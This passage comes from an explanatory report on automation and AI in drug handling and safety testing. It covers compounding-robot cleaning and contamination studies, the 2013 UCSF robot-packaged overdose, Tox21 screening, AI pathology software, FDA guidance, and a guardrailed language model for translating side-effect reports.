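Cleaning has up to four steps. Staff deactivate the drug with a chemical if possible, wipe away the residue, clean the surface with detergent, and then disinfect it if the area must be sterile. A ventilated robot enclosure fits the chapter's definition of a containment cabinet, so staff must decontaminate it at least once a day when in use and after any spill. They must also decontaminate the work surface between different drugs and clean the space beneath the work tray at least monthly. Opening that space disturbs the airflow that protects the worker,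 so whoever cleans it may need a respirator.

All work in a cabinet must stop while someone repairs it. Afterwards, staff must decontaminate, clean and disinfect every surface and wait for the air to recover, so a ten-minute repair can delay work for much longer. The chapter calls for decontamination before and after an inspector certifies the cabinet, but for repairs it specifies only the cleaning afterwards. A careful designated person would also require decontamination before a repair, because the engineer has to reach inside the cabinet. The engineer may work for the manufacturer, and it is less clear that the training rules for healthcare personnel cover visitors.

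Wipe sampling, in which staff swab surfaces and send the swabs to a laboratory, is the closest thing to a functional test of all this. USP says that organisations "should" do it at least every six months. If they find measurable contamination, the designated person "must" identify and contain the cause, but an organisation that never samples will have no result to act on. There is also no agreed limit for acceptable residue. The chapter gives one example of measurable contamination, more than 1 nanogram of the drug cyclophosphamide per square centimetre, because some studies found that exposed workers had absorbed the drug at such levels.

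### The 2012 comparison

The best-known test of a compounding robot is now mostly of historical interest. In *Impact of Robotic Antineoplastic Preparation on Safety, Workflow, and Costs*, Seger, Churchill and colleagues (2012) observed 1,421 preparations made by hand in a teaching hospital's pharmacy and then 972 made with a robot.

| | By hand | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Serious medication errors | 0.7% | 0.7% |
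| Staff safety events | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Doses that failed an accuracy measurement | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| Average preparation time | 7 min 24 s | 10 min 51 s |

The robot made doses more accurate and the work safer for staff, but each preparation took 47% longer. Labour costs were about the same, while spending on supplies such as syringes and connectors fell by 56%.

Accuracy improved greatly while serious errors did not, because the two measures mostly capture different mistakes. A technician measures a dose by reading the marks on a syringe, and people misread syringes by at least one mark about 4% of the time. A robot with a scale corrects that. But if a doctor orders the wrong dose, the robot will still measure it out to within a few per cent, and it does little to stop a technician from sticking a label on the wrong bag.

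The observers also recorded too few serious errors to show whether the robot made them more or less common. There were nine before the robot and seven with it. A standard calculation on those counts gives a 95% range for the robot's error rate of roughly 0.4 to 3 times the manual rate, so the results are consistent with the robot more than halving serious errors or tripling them. The difference in staff safety events is more reliable because it is based on far more cases (73 and 28), though Shin and colleagues note that people may work differently when they know they are being watched.

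### How often robots fail

The robot in the 2012 study was a CytoCare, an early model, and only 1 of the 110 doses measured was inaccurate. Other hospitals had many more problems with the same model. According to Shin and colleagues, a Saudi hospital found that 812 of 4,846 doses (17%) were more than 5% off, and 192 (4%) were more than 10% off. A hospital in Taiwan counted 123 failures in 1,028 doses. Two other models did better, with 11 failures in 525 doses in the United States and 6 in 270 in France.

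These rates are hard to compare because hospitals set different limits and used different drugs. They also tend to choose drugs that suit the robot. Bhakta, Colavecchia and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation and evaluation of a sterile compounding robot*, tested a robot on only four cancer drugs. *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a Chinese hospital that used its two robots only for drugs that staff had first checked against set standards. The hospital found errors within 3%.

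Staff may have to correct a failed dose even if it never reaches a patient. At a US cancer centre, the robot put too little drug into 85 of 7,384 doses, and staff had to add the rest by hand. This meant handling the drug directly, which the robot was supposed to prevent. Mechanical problems were the most common cause of failures there, ahead of human error and trouble with the software interface.

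Much of the gain in accuracy comes from weighing the drugs, which a pharmacy can do without a robot. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of technology-assisted versus manual sterile compounding on safety and efficiency*, studied a Toronto pharmacy where technicians kept mixing by hand but used software that checked barcodes and weights. Each dose went through six to ten checks, up from three or four. Wrong-drug errors fell from 5 in 1,350 preparations to none in 1,565. The software also caught 11 cases in 1,272 where the wrong amount had gone into the final container. The old process had caught none, almost certainly because nobody can see how much drug has been injected into a bag. Mixing took 80 seconds longer on average.

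Pang and colleagues compared a robot with this kind of weight-checked manual work in 2020. Both were similarly accurate, according to their abstract in IVTEAM's *Intravenous oncology infusions compounded via robotics*. The robot was slower but needed less human intervention. They concluded that hospitals should choose mainly on other grounds, such as cost, drug waste and employee safety.

Bhakta and colleagues estimated that their robot would save $129,477 a year and pay for itself in 8.6 years, which implies that it cost about $1.1 million. A hospital that had to replace the robot after seven years would lose money. The Saudi hospital's robot took a seven-hour shift to make what staff could make by hand in two to three hours.

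Tames (2024), in slides for European hospital pharmacists, gives an average robot output of nine preparations an hour and warns that robots are not suited to peaks in demand because they work at a constant rate. Tames suggests preparing doses ahead of time, sometimes before the doctor has issued the prescription, and holding them in quarantine until needed. If the prescription changes, the pharmacy tries to reuse the dose for another patient. Tames reports discarding only 3.2% of doses made this way. The method depends on people catching every late prescription change, because the dose has already been made.

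### Where the residue ends up

If a scale can provide the accuracy, the main reason to use a robot is to protect staff. To test that protection, researchers have wiped surfaces and finished bags and counted the samples with detectable drug. The counts below are from Shin and colleagues.

| Study and robot | Work area, by hand | Work area, robot | Bags, by hand | Bags, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
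| Italy, 2016, APOTECAchemo | 12 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Japan, 2017, APOTECAchemo | 1 of 2 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Netherlands, 2020, APOTECAchemo | 0 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| Germany, 2018, APOTECAchemo | – | – | 23 of 30 | 18 of 60 |
| Germany, 2018, CytoCare | – | – | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Pooling the four studies, Shin and colleagues found that the odds of contamination were 82% lower for bags from the APOTECAchemo than for bags that staff had filled by hand. They left out the CytoCare, whose bags in Germany were slightly worse than the manual ones, so the result applies only to the APOTECAchemo. The Japanese study, *Performance evaluation of the compounding robot, APOTECAchemo, for injectable anticancer drugs* (Iwamoto, Morikawa and colleagues, 2017), lists an author from Loccioni, the Italian company that makes the APOTECAchemo.

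The pooled odds of contamination in the work area were about four times higher with the robot, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.4 to 52, so the robot could have raised or lowered contamination. Shin and colleagues conclude that robots reduced contamination there, but their analysis does not support this.

Together, the figures suggest that a good robot protects the people who handle the bag afterwards, such as the nurse who hangs it, more reliably than it protects the technician who cleans up. Pharmacies that buy one should probably swab the inside more often than every six months, at least in the first year.

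### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

Dispensing robots have other weaknesses. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) installed one in 2010 for $7 million. It took pills from shelves, sealed them in barcoded packets and bound the packets on plastic rings. UCSF (2011) announced that the system had prepared 350,000 doses without error.

In July 2013, the robot packaged about 38 tablets of the antibiotic Septra as one dose for a 16-year-old boy who should have received one tablet. The boy had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). The danger came entirely from the quantity. Septra is not a hazardous drug in the occupational sense, because it poses no special danger to the staff who handle it, so chapter 800 would not have applied. Robert Wachter, a senior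 physician at UCSF, later investigated the case and wrote a book about it.

The mistake began with a unit. A Septra tablet of the usual strength contains 160 milligrams of one of its two ingredients, and the boy weighed about 38.5 kilograms. An order for 160 milligrams is one tablet. An order for 160 milligrams *per kilogram* is 160 × 38.5 = 6,160 milligrams, or 38½ tablets, which matches what the robot packaged. (Some accounts round this up to 39.)

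The doctor who entered the order, and then the pharmacist who reviewed it, could have caught the error. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the right number and missed the wrong unit. He added that a handwritten order would have given the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them, and that "38½ pills" is much harder to overlook than "mg/kg". The Hospitalist reports that the computer flagged the dose as too high, but each time a person let it through.

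A pharmacist checking the robot's output might have caught the wrong order, but the hospital had removed that check. The pharmacist in the case told Wachter that the hospital had dropped it "because the idea is you're paying so much money because it's so accurate", in a passage the writer Nicholas Carr quotes on his blog Rough Type. Technicians only sorted the robot's packets by location and put them in a bin. The robot was accurate in the sense that it packaged what the order specified, so the boy's 38½ tablets counted as a correct dose. Its record of 350,000 doses without an error therefore gave no assurance that anyone would notice a wrong order.

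The nurse was the last check before the boy took the pills. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse but didn't because the head nurse was busy. She scanned the first packet, and the scan showed the dose as correct. She wondered whether the boy might be in a research study, then gave him the pills, which filled half a cup. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

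The nurse had noticed the problem and tried to check it, although her decision looks like automation bias. Her scanner compared the packet with the order, and the order was wrong. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists the factors the hospital blamed in its own analysis: an overly complicated ordering program, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, a busy and distracting pharmacy, too many alerts, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

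Carr argues that a pharmacist or technician who had to pick out the pills would almost certainly have noticed the overdose. That is plausible, but people who handle the drugs can still miss an error. A case report on PSNet, a US government site about patient safety, describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 milligrams of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as 8,000. She took 32 vials from three dispensing machines, needed two bags to hold the dose, and gave it to the patient, who died within minutes. Comparing the vials with the order would have prevented that death. At UCSF, the same comparison confirmed the overdose because the order itself was wrong. Hospitals need to check both that the drug matches the order and that the order is right for the patient.

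People can also load the wrong drug into a dispensing robot. Pharmacy Times' *Robots Can't Beat Risky Practices* describes a community pharmacy that found two different drugs mixed in one of its robot's storage cells after a patient received both in one container. Technicians are supposed to scan the cell and then every bottle they add to it. A single mistake can affect everyone whose prescription the robot fills from that cell.

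USP bans pharmacies from putting tablets or capsules of cancer drugs into automatic counting or packaging machines, because the machines can grind them into dust that staff breathe in.

### Alert fatigue and hard limits

Alert fatigue is the habit people develop of dismissing warnings when most of them turn out not to matter. If only one alert in 500 points to real danger, a pharmacist who dismisses every alert without reading it will be right 99.8% of the time. Each dismissal also saves a few seconds on a busy shift. Telling staff to pay more attention doesn't reduce the number of unimportant alerts or the time saved by dismissing them.

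The same thing can happen with a much smaller error. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who should have received about 62 micrograms of the heart drug digoxin. The order was for 625. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose and did not call the doctor, although hospital policy required it. A nurse then gave the drug as ordered.

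A hospital can instead make extreme doses impossible to order. When UCSF set up its records system, it chose not to block doses several times higher than the published maximum, according to a repost of Wachter's account on Slackfeed (2015). That choice is defensible at a teaching hospital, where patients with rare diseases or in drug trials may need unusual doses, and a block could delay urgent treatment.

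But that argument applies only to doses slightly or moderately above the maximum. Very few patients need ten times the maximum dose of any drug, and a limit of, say, five times the maximum would have stopped the Septra order while rarely hindering doctors. A second doctor could unlock the order in exceptional cases. Below the limit, a warning about a dose four times too large could at least look different from one about a dose 10% too large.

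### Why a second check adds less than it seems

Wachter draws on the psychologist James Reason, who compared safety checks to slices of Swiss cheese. An error gets through only when the holes in every slice line up. Wachter argues in a passage on Longreads that shrinking the holes or adding slices generally works better than trying to eliminate human error. An extra check helps less if it shares the weaknesses of the first, as is also true of a spare pod on a blowout preventer.

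Suppose that two people each miss 10% of wrong orders. The chance that both miss one is

chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses what the first missed

If the two checks are independent, the second person misses 10% of the errors the first missed, so 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors get past both. If the second person misses half of what the first missed, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% get past both. The table extends this to more checks, and its last column assumes that each later person misses half of the errors that reach them.

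| Number of checks | All independent | Each later check misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.25% |

With four independent checks, one wrong order in 10,000 reaches a patient, compared with one in 80 if the checks are dependent. Each checker's individual record would not reveal the difference, because the second checker can still miss exactly 10% overall by missing half of the hard cases and about 6% of the easy ones.

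Checks become dependent on one another for ordinary reasons. A confusing screen can mislead both the doctor and the pharmacist. The second person may look less carefully because the first has already approved the order, or both may be tired at the end of the same shift. At UCSF, the later steps depended almost completely on the order. The robot and the barcode scanner both used it to define the correct dose, so neither could have found a mistake in it.

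A pharmacy can make a second check more independent by changing what the checker looks at. A second pharmacist could work out the dose from the patient's weight and diagnosis before seeing the first pharmacist's answer. A nurse's scanner could compare the number of tablets with the usual maximum as well as with the order. The scale in a compounding robot is a good independent check on the technician's measuring because it relies only on the drug's weight, but this also means it can't catch a wrong prescription.

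A pharmacy could also measure how much its checks depend on each other. It could mix 200 wrong orders with ordinary ones in a training copy of its system and have two pharmacists review them all as usual. If the first misses 20 and the second misses 2 of those 20, the checks are close to independent. If the second misses 10 of those 20, the pharmacy has a good reason to redesign the screen or the procedure before it pays for a third check.

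## Automated toxicity testing and the scientists who sign for it

Pharmacists know which drugs are dangerous to handle partly because laboratories tested those drugs for harm before any patient took them. A company usually tests a candidate drug on cells and then on animals. A regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, reviews the results before the company may give the drug to volunteers.

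Machines now do part of this work. Robots run assays, tests that measure how cells react to a compound. Computer models predict toxicity from earlier data, and other software examines images of tissue from the test animals. The robots are conventional automation, while the newer image software uses machine learning. Prediction models can use either approach.

### What animal tests can miss

In a typical animal study, staff give groups of animals different doses for weeks or months. A pathologist then examines thin slices of their organs for damage. The highest dose that did no visible harm helps the company choose a starting dose for people.

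Animal tests can miss a drug's danger to people. According to FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), monkeys had tolerated the antibody TGN1412 at up to 500 times the dose planned for a 2006 human trial. All six healthy volunteers who received it had a violent immune reaction within minutes, which led to multiple organ failure. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys.

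FDA says that tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But Vessillier and colleagues, in a 2015 paper that FDA itself cites, found that whole-blood versions of these tests predicted the TGN1412 reaction poorly. Tests on human cells can also give misleading results, and much depends on how the laboratory sets them up.

### A plate's route through the Tox21 robot

Tox21 is a US programme that screens chemicals for signs of toxicity. *Performance of the BG1Luc ER TA Method in a qHTS Format* lists its partners as FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the National Toxicology Program and a National Institutes of Health centre that houses the robot. The Tox21 library of about 10,000 samples includes drugs, pesticides, food additives and cosmetics. It contains 8,971 different substances, according to *Exploring NCATS in-house biomedical data for evidence-based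 drug repurposing*.

People choose the chemicals before the robot starts. In the programme's first phase, the National Toxicology Program and the EPA each chose about half of some 2,800 chemicals. Scientists also have to adapt every assay to the robot. Someone has to grow the cells, dissolve the compounds and check that the compounds haven't decayed in storage, because the robot will test a spoiled sample the same way as a good one.

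Each plate has 1,536 wells. In a common type of assay, scientists alter cells to glow when a compound activates a particular receptor, such as the oestrogen receptor. The robot combines the cells and compounds, waits, and measures the light. *Modelling the Tox21 10 K chemical profiles for in vivo toxicity prediction* reports 408 plates for each of 30 assays, or about 627,000 wells per assay, which is too many to fill by hand.

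Software then converts each reading into a percentage. *Comparison of Points of Departure for Health Risk Assessment* describes how it compares the reading with two sets of wells on the same plate, one containing only solvent and the other a control compound known to work:

activity = 100 × (reading − solvent) / (control − solvent)

If the solvent wells read 200, the control wells 1,200 and a compound 700, the compound's activity is 50%. The software also corrects for patterns across the plate, using solvent-only plates from the beginning and end of the stack.

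The control compound also gives maintainers a functional test on every plate, which the Deepwater Horizon's deadman never had. The compound appears at 16 concentrations, each in two wells, and should produce nearly the same curve every time. If the curve shifts on one plate, someone has to find out whether the cells, the dispenser or the light reader failed, and decide whether to repeat the plate. A slow drift over many plates suggests that an instrument needs calibrating. The test can miss some faults, such as a blocked nozzle above another column, which would leave the control curve intact.

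For each compound, the software fits a curve known as the Hill equation to the results at about 15 concentrations:

response = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (AC₅₀ / concentration)ⁿ)

AC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and *n* sets how steep the curve is. *Improving the Human Hazard Characterization of Chemicals* explains how the programme grades each curve by the size of the effect, the number of points above background and the quality of the fit. The grade helps classify compounds as active, inconclusive or negative.

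### Deciding that a signal is real

The software applies the grades, but scientists choose the cut-offs and decide what to test again. They need to retest because most compounds are inactive in any one assay, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 500 of 10,000 compounds affect a receptor, and the assay detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It will flag 450 compounds correctly and 380 wrongly. Testing the flagged compounds in a second assay with the same error rates would leave 405 correct and about 15 wrong, provided its errors were independent of the first assay's.

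According to *Advances in Cytotoxicity Testing*, general damage to cells dominated many of the early results from Tox21 and a related programme. A compound that blocks a receptor dims the cells' glow, but so does one that kills the cells, and repeating the assay would give the same wrong answer. Researchers therefore began to supplement the main test with a measure of how many cells were still alive. If the glow and the number of living cells fell together, they classed the signal as false.

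The next step is a follow-up assay on the most interesting compounds. *Use of Tox21 Screening Data to Evaluate the COVID-19 Drug Candidates* reports three runs for most of its follow-up assays but relies on the original screening values for four drugs.

Other researchers use the results to predict toxicity by computer. The Tox21 modelling study grouped compounds that behaved alike across all 30 assays, such as those that act like oestrogen. A new compound with a similar pattern of results would be suspect even if nobody had tested it on animals. Missing data limit this method. In the drug-repurposing study, only 7,170 of the 8,971 substances had results from every assay, so the researchers left out a fifth of the library.

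### The people who sign for a safety study

Tox21 screens chemicals to find which ones to study further. Safety studies that companies submit to regulators usually have to follow stricter rules, known as good laboratory practice (GLP). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes principles of GLP and answers laboratories' questions about them. Its answers, some dating from August 2026, describe the following duties.

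| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Test facility management | Provide suitable staff, equipment and procedures, and make sure that software has passed validation |
| Study director | State whether the study followed GLP, judge whether any departure affects the results, and sign later corrections |
| Study pathologist | Read the tissue slides, sign and date the findings, and take final responsibility for them when a colleague reviews them during the study |
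| Quality-assurance unit | Inspect critical stages of the study and the final report, tell management about problems, and sign a separate statement |

These duties assume a person others can question. Inspectors may ask which quality-assurance auditor did a particular job and then look at that auditor's training records. If a study director leaves, the replacement has to sign any correction. Software can record that a sample spent a night at the wrong temperature, but a person still has to judge whether the results are usable, defend that judgement to an inspector and accept the consequences if it was wrong.

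The separate roles also protect against conflicts of interest, which the OECD tells laboratories to consider before they give one person two jobs. A laboratory that used the same program to read its slides and audit the readings would lose that protection even if the program were very accurate.

Automation also adds to the laboratory's own work. Management is responsible for keeping software validated, including software from an outside supplier. The OECD's testing guidelines refer to some free programs, but the OECD has not validated them and does not guarantee that anyone will maintain them. A laboratory that modifies one must validate it fully.

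### Current guidance on slide-reading software

A scanner can turn a glass slide into a detailed digital image. The OECD lets pathologists work from such images if the images are faithful copies that staff can trace back to the original tissue. FDA's final guidance, *Use of Whole Slide Imaging in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* (2023), covers how laboratories should use and manage them. FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* explains that the glass slides remain the official specimens, and laboratories must keep them. The study pathologist commonly reads the slides first, and one or more other pathologists then review the findings, according to RAPS's *FDA final guidance clarifies whole slide imaging*.

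The OECD's answers don't cover AI that interprets the images, but its general rules fairly clearly imply that a laboratory using such software would have to validate it and describe it in the study plan and the final report, and that the pathologist would still sign the findings.

Developers have already built models for particular kinds of damage. *Application of deep learning convolutional neural networks* lists earlier ones for enlarged liver cells, damage to the retina and a heart disease, and introduces another for a stomach cancer in mice. That cancer grows in the forestomach, a part of the rodent stomach that people lack, so even if the model's results were perfect, toxicologists would still have to decide how much the tumour matters for patients.

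PathAI's *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-based tool for interpretable abnormality detection* (2025) describes a more general tool that marks abnormal areas on slides from treated rats. PathAI sells such software and expects it to be faster and more consistent than manual reading. In *Toxicologic Pathology Forum Opinion on the Future of Histopathology* (2025), Thoolen, Bradley and colleagues argue that digital slides are ready for a pathologist's first reading in GLP studies, and list compatibility with AI as one of the benefits.

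### How the software compares with pathologists

The available comparisons mostly involve human patients. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence–enabled histology exhibits comparable accuracy to pathologists in assessing histological remission*, covers tissue from people with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. It pools 25 sets of results from AI models and five from pathologists. If every study measured the same underlying accuracy, the pathologists missed 2% of positive cases and the AI models missed 4%. Allowing accuracy to vary between studies raises these estimates to 8% and 16%, though chance could explain that gap (P = 0.06). When pathologists called a case negative, they were wrong 6% of the time, compared with 20% for AI.

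Calling these figures "comparable" is generous. The AI models recognised negative cases about as well as pathologists did. A further analysis found no significant difference on any measure, but five sets of pathologists' results are too few to show that the models and pathologists perform equally well.

The reference answer can also be uncertain, so a published error rate depends on whose reading the researchers treated as correct. *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a 2025 study from Japan, compared estimates of how much of a lung sample was tumour from local pathologists, an AI program and a committee of experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI scored 0.65 against the committee and the local pathologists scored 0.59, with overlapping margins of error. The AI and the local pathologists agreed with each other least, at 0.47.

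The bowel meta-analysis scores AI and pathologists separately, so it can't show how a pathologist performs after seeing the software's answer. The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gives a better idea of this. Some of its pathologists gave up correct answers after seeing the software's wrong ones.

A few mistakes can matter a great deal in a cancer study, where toxicologists compare how many animals in each group developed tumours. Suppose that none of 50 untreated mice has a certain tumour and six of 50 treated mice do. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 2.7% of the time. If the software misses one tumour and the pathologist trusts it, the count falls to five and the figure rises to 5.6%, above the 5% limit many researchers use for statistical significance.

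Pathologists who record their own findings before they see the software's are less exposed to this. They also save less time, which is much of the reason to buy the software. A reasonable compromise is to use the software as a second reader, so that it can prompt a pathologist to re-examine a slide but a pathologist still examines every slide.

### FDA's framework for AI models

In January 2025 FDA published a draft, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which proposes how to judge whether an AI model's output is credible. It applies only to models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, as Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* notes. The process has seven steps:

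1. Define the question that the model should help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and the other evidence beside it.
3. Assess the risk of using the model.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A program that looks for liver damage has low influence if it only sorts slides by priority and a pathologist reads them all, but high influence if it clears slides that nobody then reads. The company needs far stronger evidence for the second use. If the model does not meet that standard, the company can reduce its influence by adding other evidence.

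This is more useful than a single pass mark for accuracy. However, the company makes the first assessment of its own model's risk and has a reason to call it low. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that the FDA is also concerned about variability in training data. A model trained on one laboratory's slides may do worse on another's because the second laboratory stains its tissue a different shade.

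The framework was still a draft in autumn 2026. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows no final version up to 20 October, although the list omits at least one other document from May. FDA had agreed ten general principles for AI with the European Medicines Agency in January, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. FDA received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, so companies were using these models well before the framework existed.

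*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer all left FDA in 2026. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but the departures make it harder to predict when the framework will be final.

### The plan to use fewer animals

In April 2025 FDA also published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*. FDA plans to replace animal studies step by step with cell tests, computer models and organ chips, small devices that hold living human cells. It began with monoclonal antibodies, the class of drug that includes TGN1412, and wants animal studies eventually to become the exception.

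| Measure | Published | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey studies of three months instead of six for many antibodies | December 2025 | Draft |
| Principles for judging non-animal methods | March 2026 | Draft |
| Fewer animal studies for some cancer drugs | May 2026 | Draft |
| Rule that replaces "animal" with "nonclinical" in the regulations | September 2026 | Due to take effect on 4 February 2027 |

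The *Crossroads2029 Progress Report* (2026) from NAVS, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, mentions the cancer-drug draft. According to FDA (2026), the September rule does not ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. FDA will withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections by 7 December, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026).

In April 2026, FDA assessed its own first year and reported that it had achieved six of its eight goals and exceeded the other two. Some of these ratings are generous. FDA counts an open database of toxicity results as achieved, but says in the same report that the full version still needs data standards and international agreements. It expects to save hundreds of monkeys and other primates a year, but it has not yet built the system that will count the animals companies use.

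The financial savings also look modest. By the FDA's figures, a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or up to $7.2 million in total. That is about 1% of a development cost of $650 million to $750 million. Shorter studies may help companies more by saving time.

### How far to rely on computed results

FDA's main scientific argument is that more than 90% of drugs that look safe in animals never win approval. This figure is weaker evidence against animal tests than it seems, since many of those drugs failed because they did not work, and it leaves out drugs that poisoned animals and so never reached people. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to run both on the same drugs, including some known to have harmed patients.

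The biological argument for testing on human cells is better. TGN1412 passed its monkey tests because monkeys differ from people, and a longer or larger monkey study would probably have had the same result. Testing on human cells avoids that particular problem.

Tests on a few cells in a well don't reproduce how a whole body works. The liver can turn a harmless compound into one that damages the kidneys, and some damage takes months to appear. The FDA accepts that animal studies may still matter where organs affect one another. It says validated alternatives exist for skin allergy and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for harm to a developing fetus or harm from long-term use.

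Under the March 2026 draft, FDA may consider a method without formal validation if it suits the question and other evidence supports it, according to National Law Review. This works well when an error in one piece of evidence is unlikely to affect the others. However, a cell assay and a computer model trained on that assay's results will tend to miss the same things.

Drug companies, regulatory specialists and laboratory-animal groups have asked FDA to stay flexible about when cancer drugs need animal tests, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*. That seems right for now. Computer predictions can already replace animal tests for the few kinds of harm with validated methods, and they can warn a company about others. A reassuring prediction about long-term harm deserves less trust until someone has checked such predictions against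 patient outcomes.

### Errors that nobody has reason to look for

Tox21's automated tests gave false signals, which researchers caught because the same pattern ran through thousands of compounds. An error about a single drug is much harder to find. If software wrongly reports damage, the company may abandon the drug and never learn that it was safe. If the software misses damage on a slide and the pathologist agrees with it, the study appears to show no harm. Researchers could then mistake any later harm to volunteers for a difference between species, and some harms emerge only from doctors' reports after approval.

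In both situations, nobody has an obvious reason to re-examine the software, and companies often keep data on abandoned drugs private. A shortage of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that human reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

Laboratories could get better evidence from the glass slides they already have to keep. A pathologist could reread a random sample of the slides that the software had cleared, without knowing which ones they were. If 300 of these slides contained no missed damage, the laboratory could be about 95% confident that the software had missed damage on fewer than 1% of cleared slides. In a study with 20,000 cleared slides, that would still allow for up to 200 mistakes. To lower that limit to 20, the pathologist would need to reread about 3,000 slides and find no missed damage.

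## Software that reads reports of drug side effects

A drug that has passed every required test can still cause harm that nobody has seen before. If it seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. Companies and regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected harm for as long as a drug is on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance. The World Health Organization set up an international monitoring programme in 1968 in response to the thalidomide disaster, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). CIOMS publishes guidance by working groups of regulators, companies and academics.

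People send in most reports of drug side effects voluntarily, so many are incomplete or inaccurate. Organisations have to process every report, and the number has grown for years, rising steeply during the COVID-19 pandemic. To keep up, they increasingly use conventional automation, machine learning and, more recently, large language models.

### One report from arrival to signal

Suppose a doctor in Osaka tells a drug company that a patient's liver failed three weeks after she started a new medicine. Practice varies between organisations, but software and people typically divide the work like this:

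| Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Check that the report identifies a reporter, a patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected drug; translate the text | Whether to ask the doctor for more details |
| Duplicate detection | Score pairs of reports by how alike they are | Whether an uncertain pair describes one patient or two |
| Coding | Suggest standard terms for the drug and the reaction | Which term fits best when several are possible |
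| Seriousness | Look for death, danger to life, a hospital stay, disability or a birth defect | Whether an unclear case counts as serious |
| Medical review | Collect the relevant facts and suggest a priority | Whether the drug probably caused the reaction |
| Signal detection | Flag drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often | Whether the pattern is real and what to do about it |

A patient's family might report a liver failure that someone else has already reported, and a database that counts it twice exaggerates the danger. Some organisations have used machine learning to find duplicates since at least the 2010s. CIOMS illustrates the difficulty with a database of a million reports, a tenth of which have a duplicate. Only one in 10 million possible pairs is then a true duplicate, or about 50,000 out of 500 billion. Software that wrongly matched one pair in 10,000 would produce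 50 million false matches. An organisation can let software flag less certain matches if a person reviews each one than if the software deletes reports automatically, because a wrong deletion removes a real patient from the count.

Coding replaces the doctor's words with terms from a standard medical dictionary, so that "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" count as the same reaction. The seriousness check then affects how quickly people look at the case.

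The medical reviewer wants to know whether the patient had hepatitis or took other medicines, and whether she recovered after stopping the drug. CIOMS warns that the data may not include such facts and that software may not fully account for them. Even experts often disagree about whether a drug caused a reaction.

One case rarely settles the question, so software also searches the whole database for patterns. Regulators began using such statistics routinely in the late 1990s. A common one is the proportional reporting ratio:

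ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

If 20 of 1,000 reports about the new drug mention liver failure (2%), against 5,000 of a million reports about other drugs (0.5%), the ratio is 4. If ten of the 20 were duplicates, the ratio would be about 2. A ratio of 4 does not mean the drug makes liver failure four times as likely, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug, and a news story can prompt a burst of reports. Specialists therefore compare the pattern with trials, published research and other data before deciding whether to warn doctors.

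### Three checks on a language model

In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested a language model on an early part of this process, turning Japanese reports into English summaries for safety staff. The drug company GSK paid for the study, employed most of its authors and supplied the reports from a database of more than 4 million cases. The researchers trained the model on past reports paired with human-written English versions and added three checks, or guardrails.

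The first check looks for documents that are not side-effect reports. It converts each document into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the lists for known reports. Given one real report and one other document, such as a Wikipedia article or a fake report, it would rate the other document as more unusual about 80% of the time.

The second check searches the Japanese original and the English output for names in a drug dictionary. If a name appears in only one of them, the model has probably invented, dropped or mistranslated it, and the case goes for further review. Hakim and colleagues treat an invented drug name as a "never event", an error the system must always prevent. They also want to remove such errors before a person reads the text, because a reviewer who corrects a false detail may later remember it as true.

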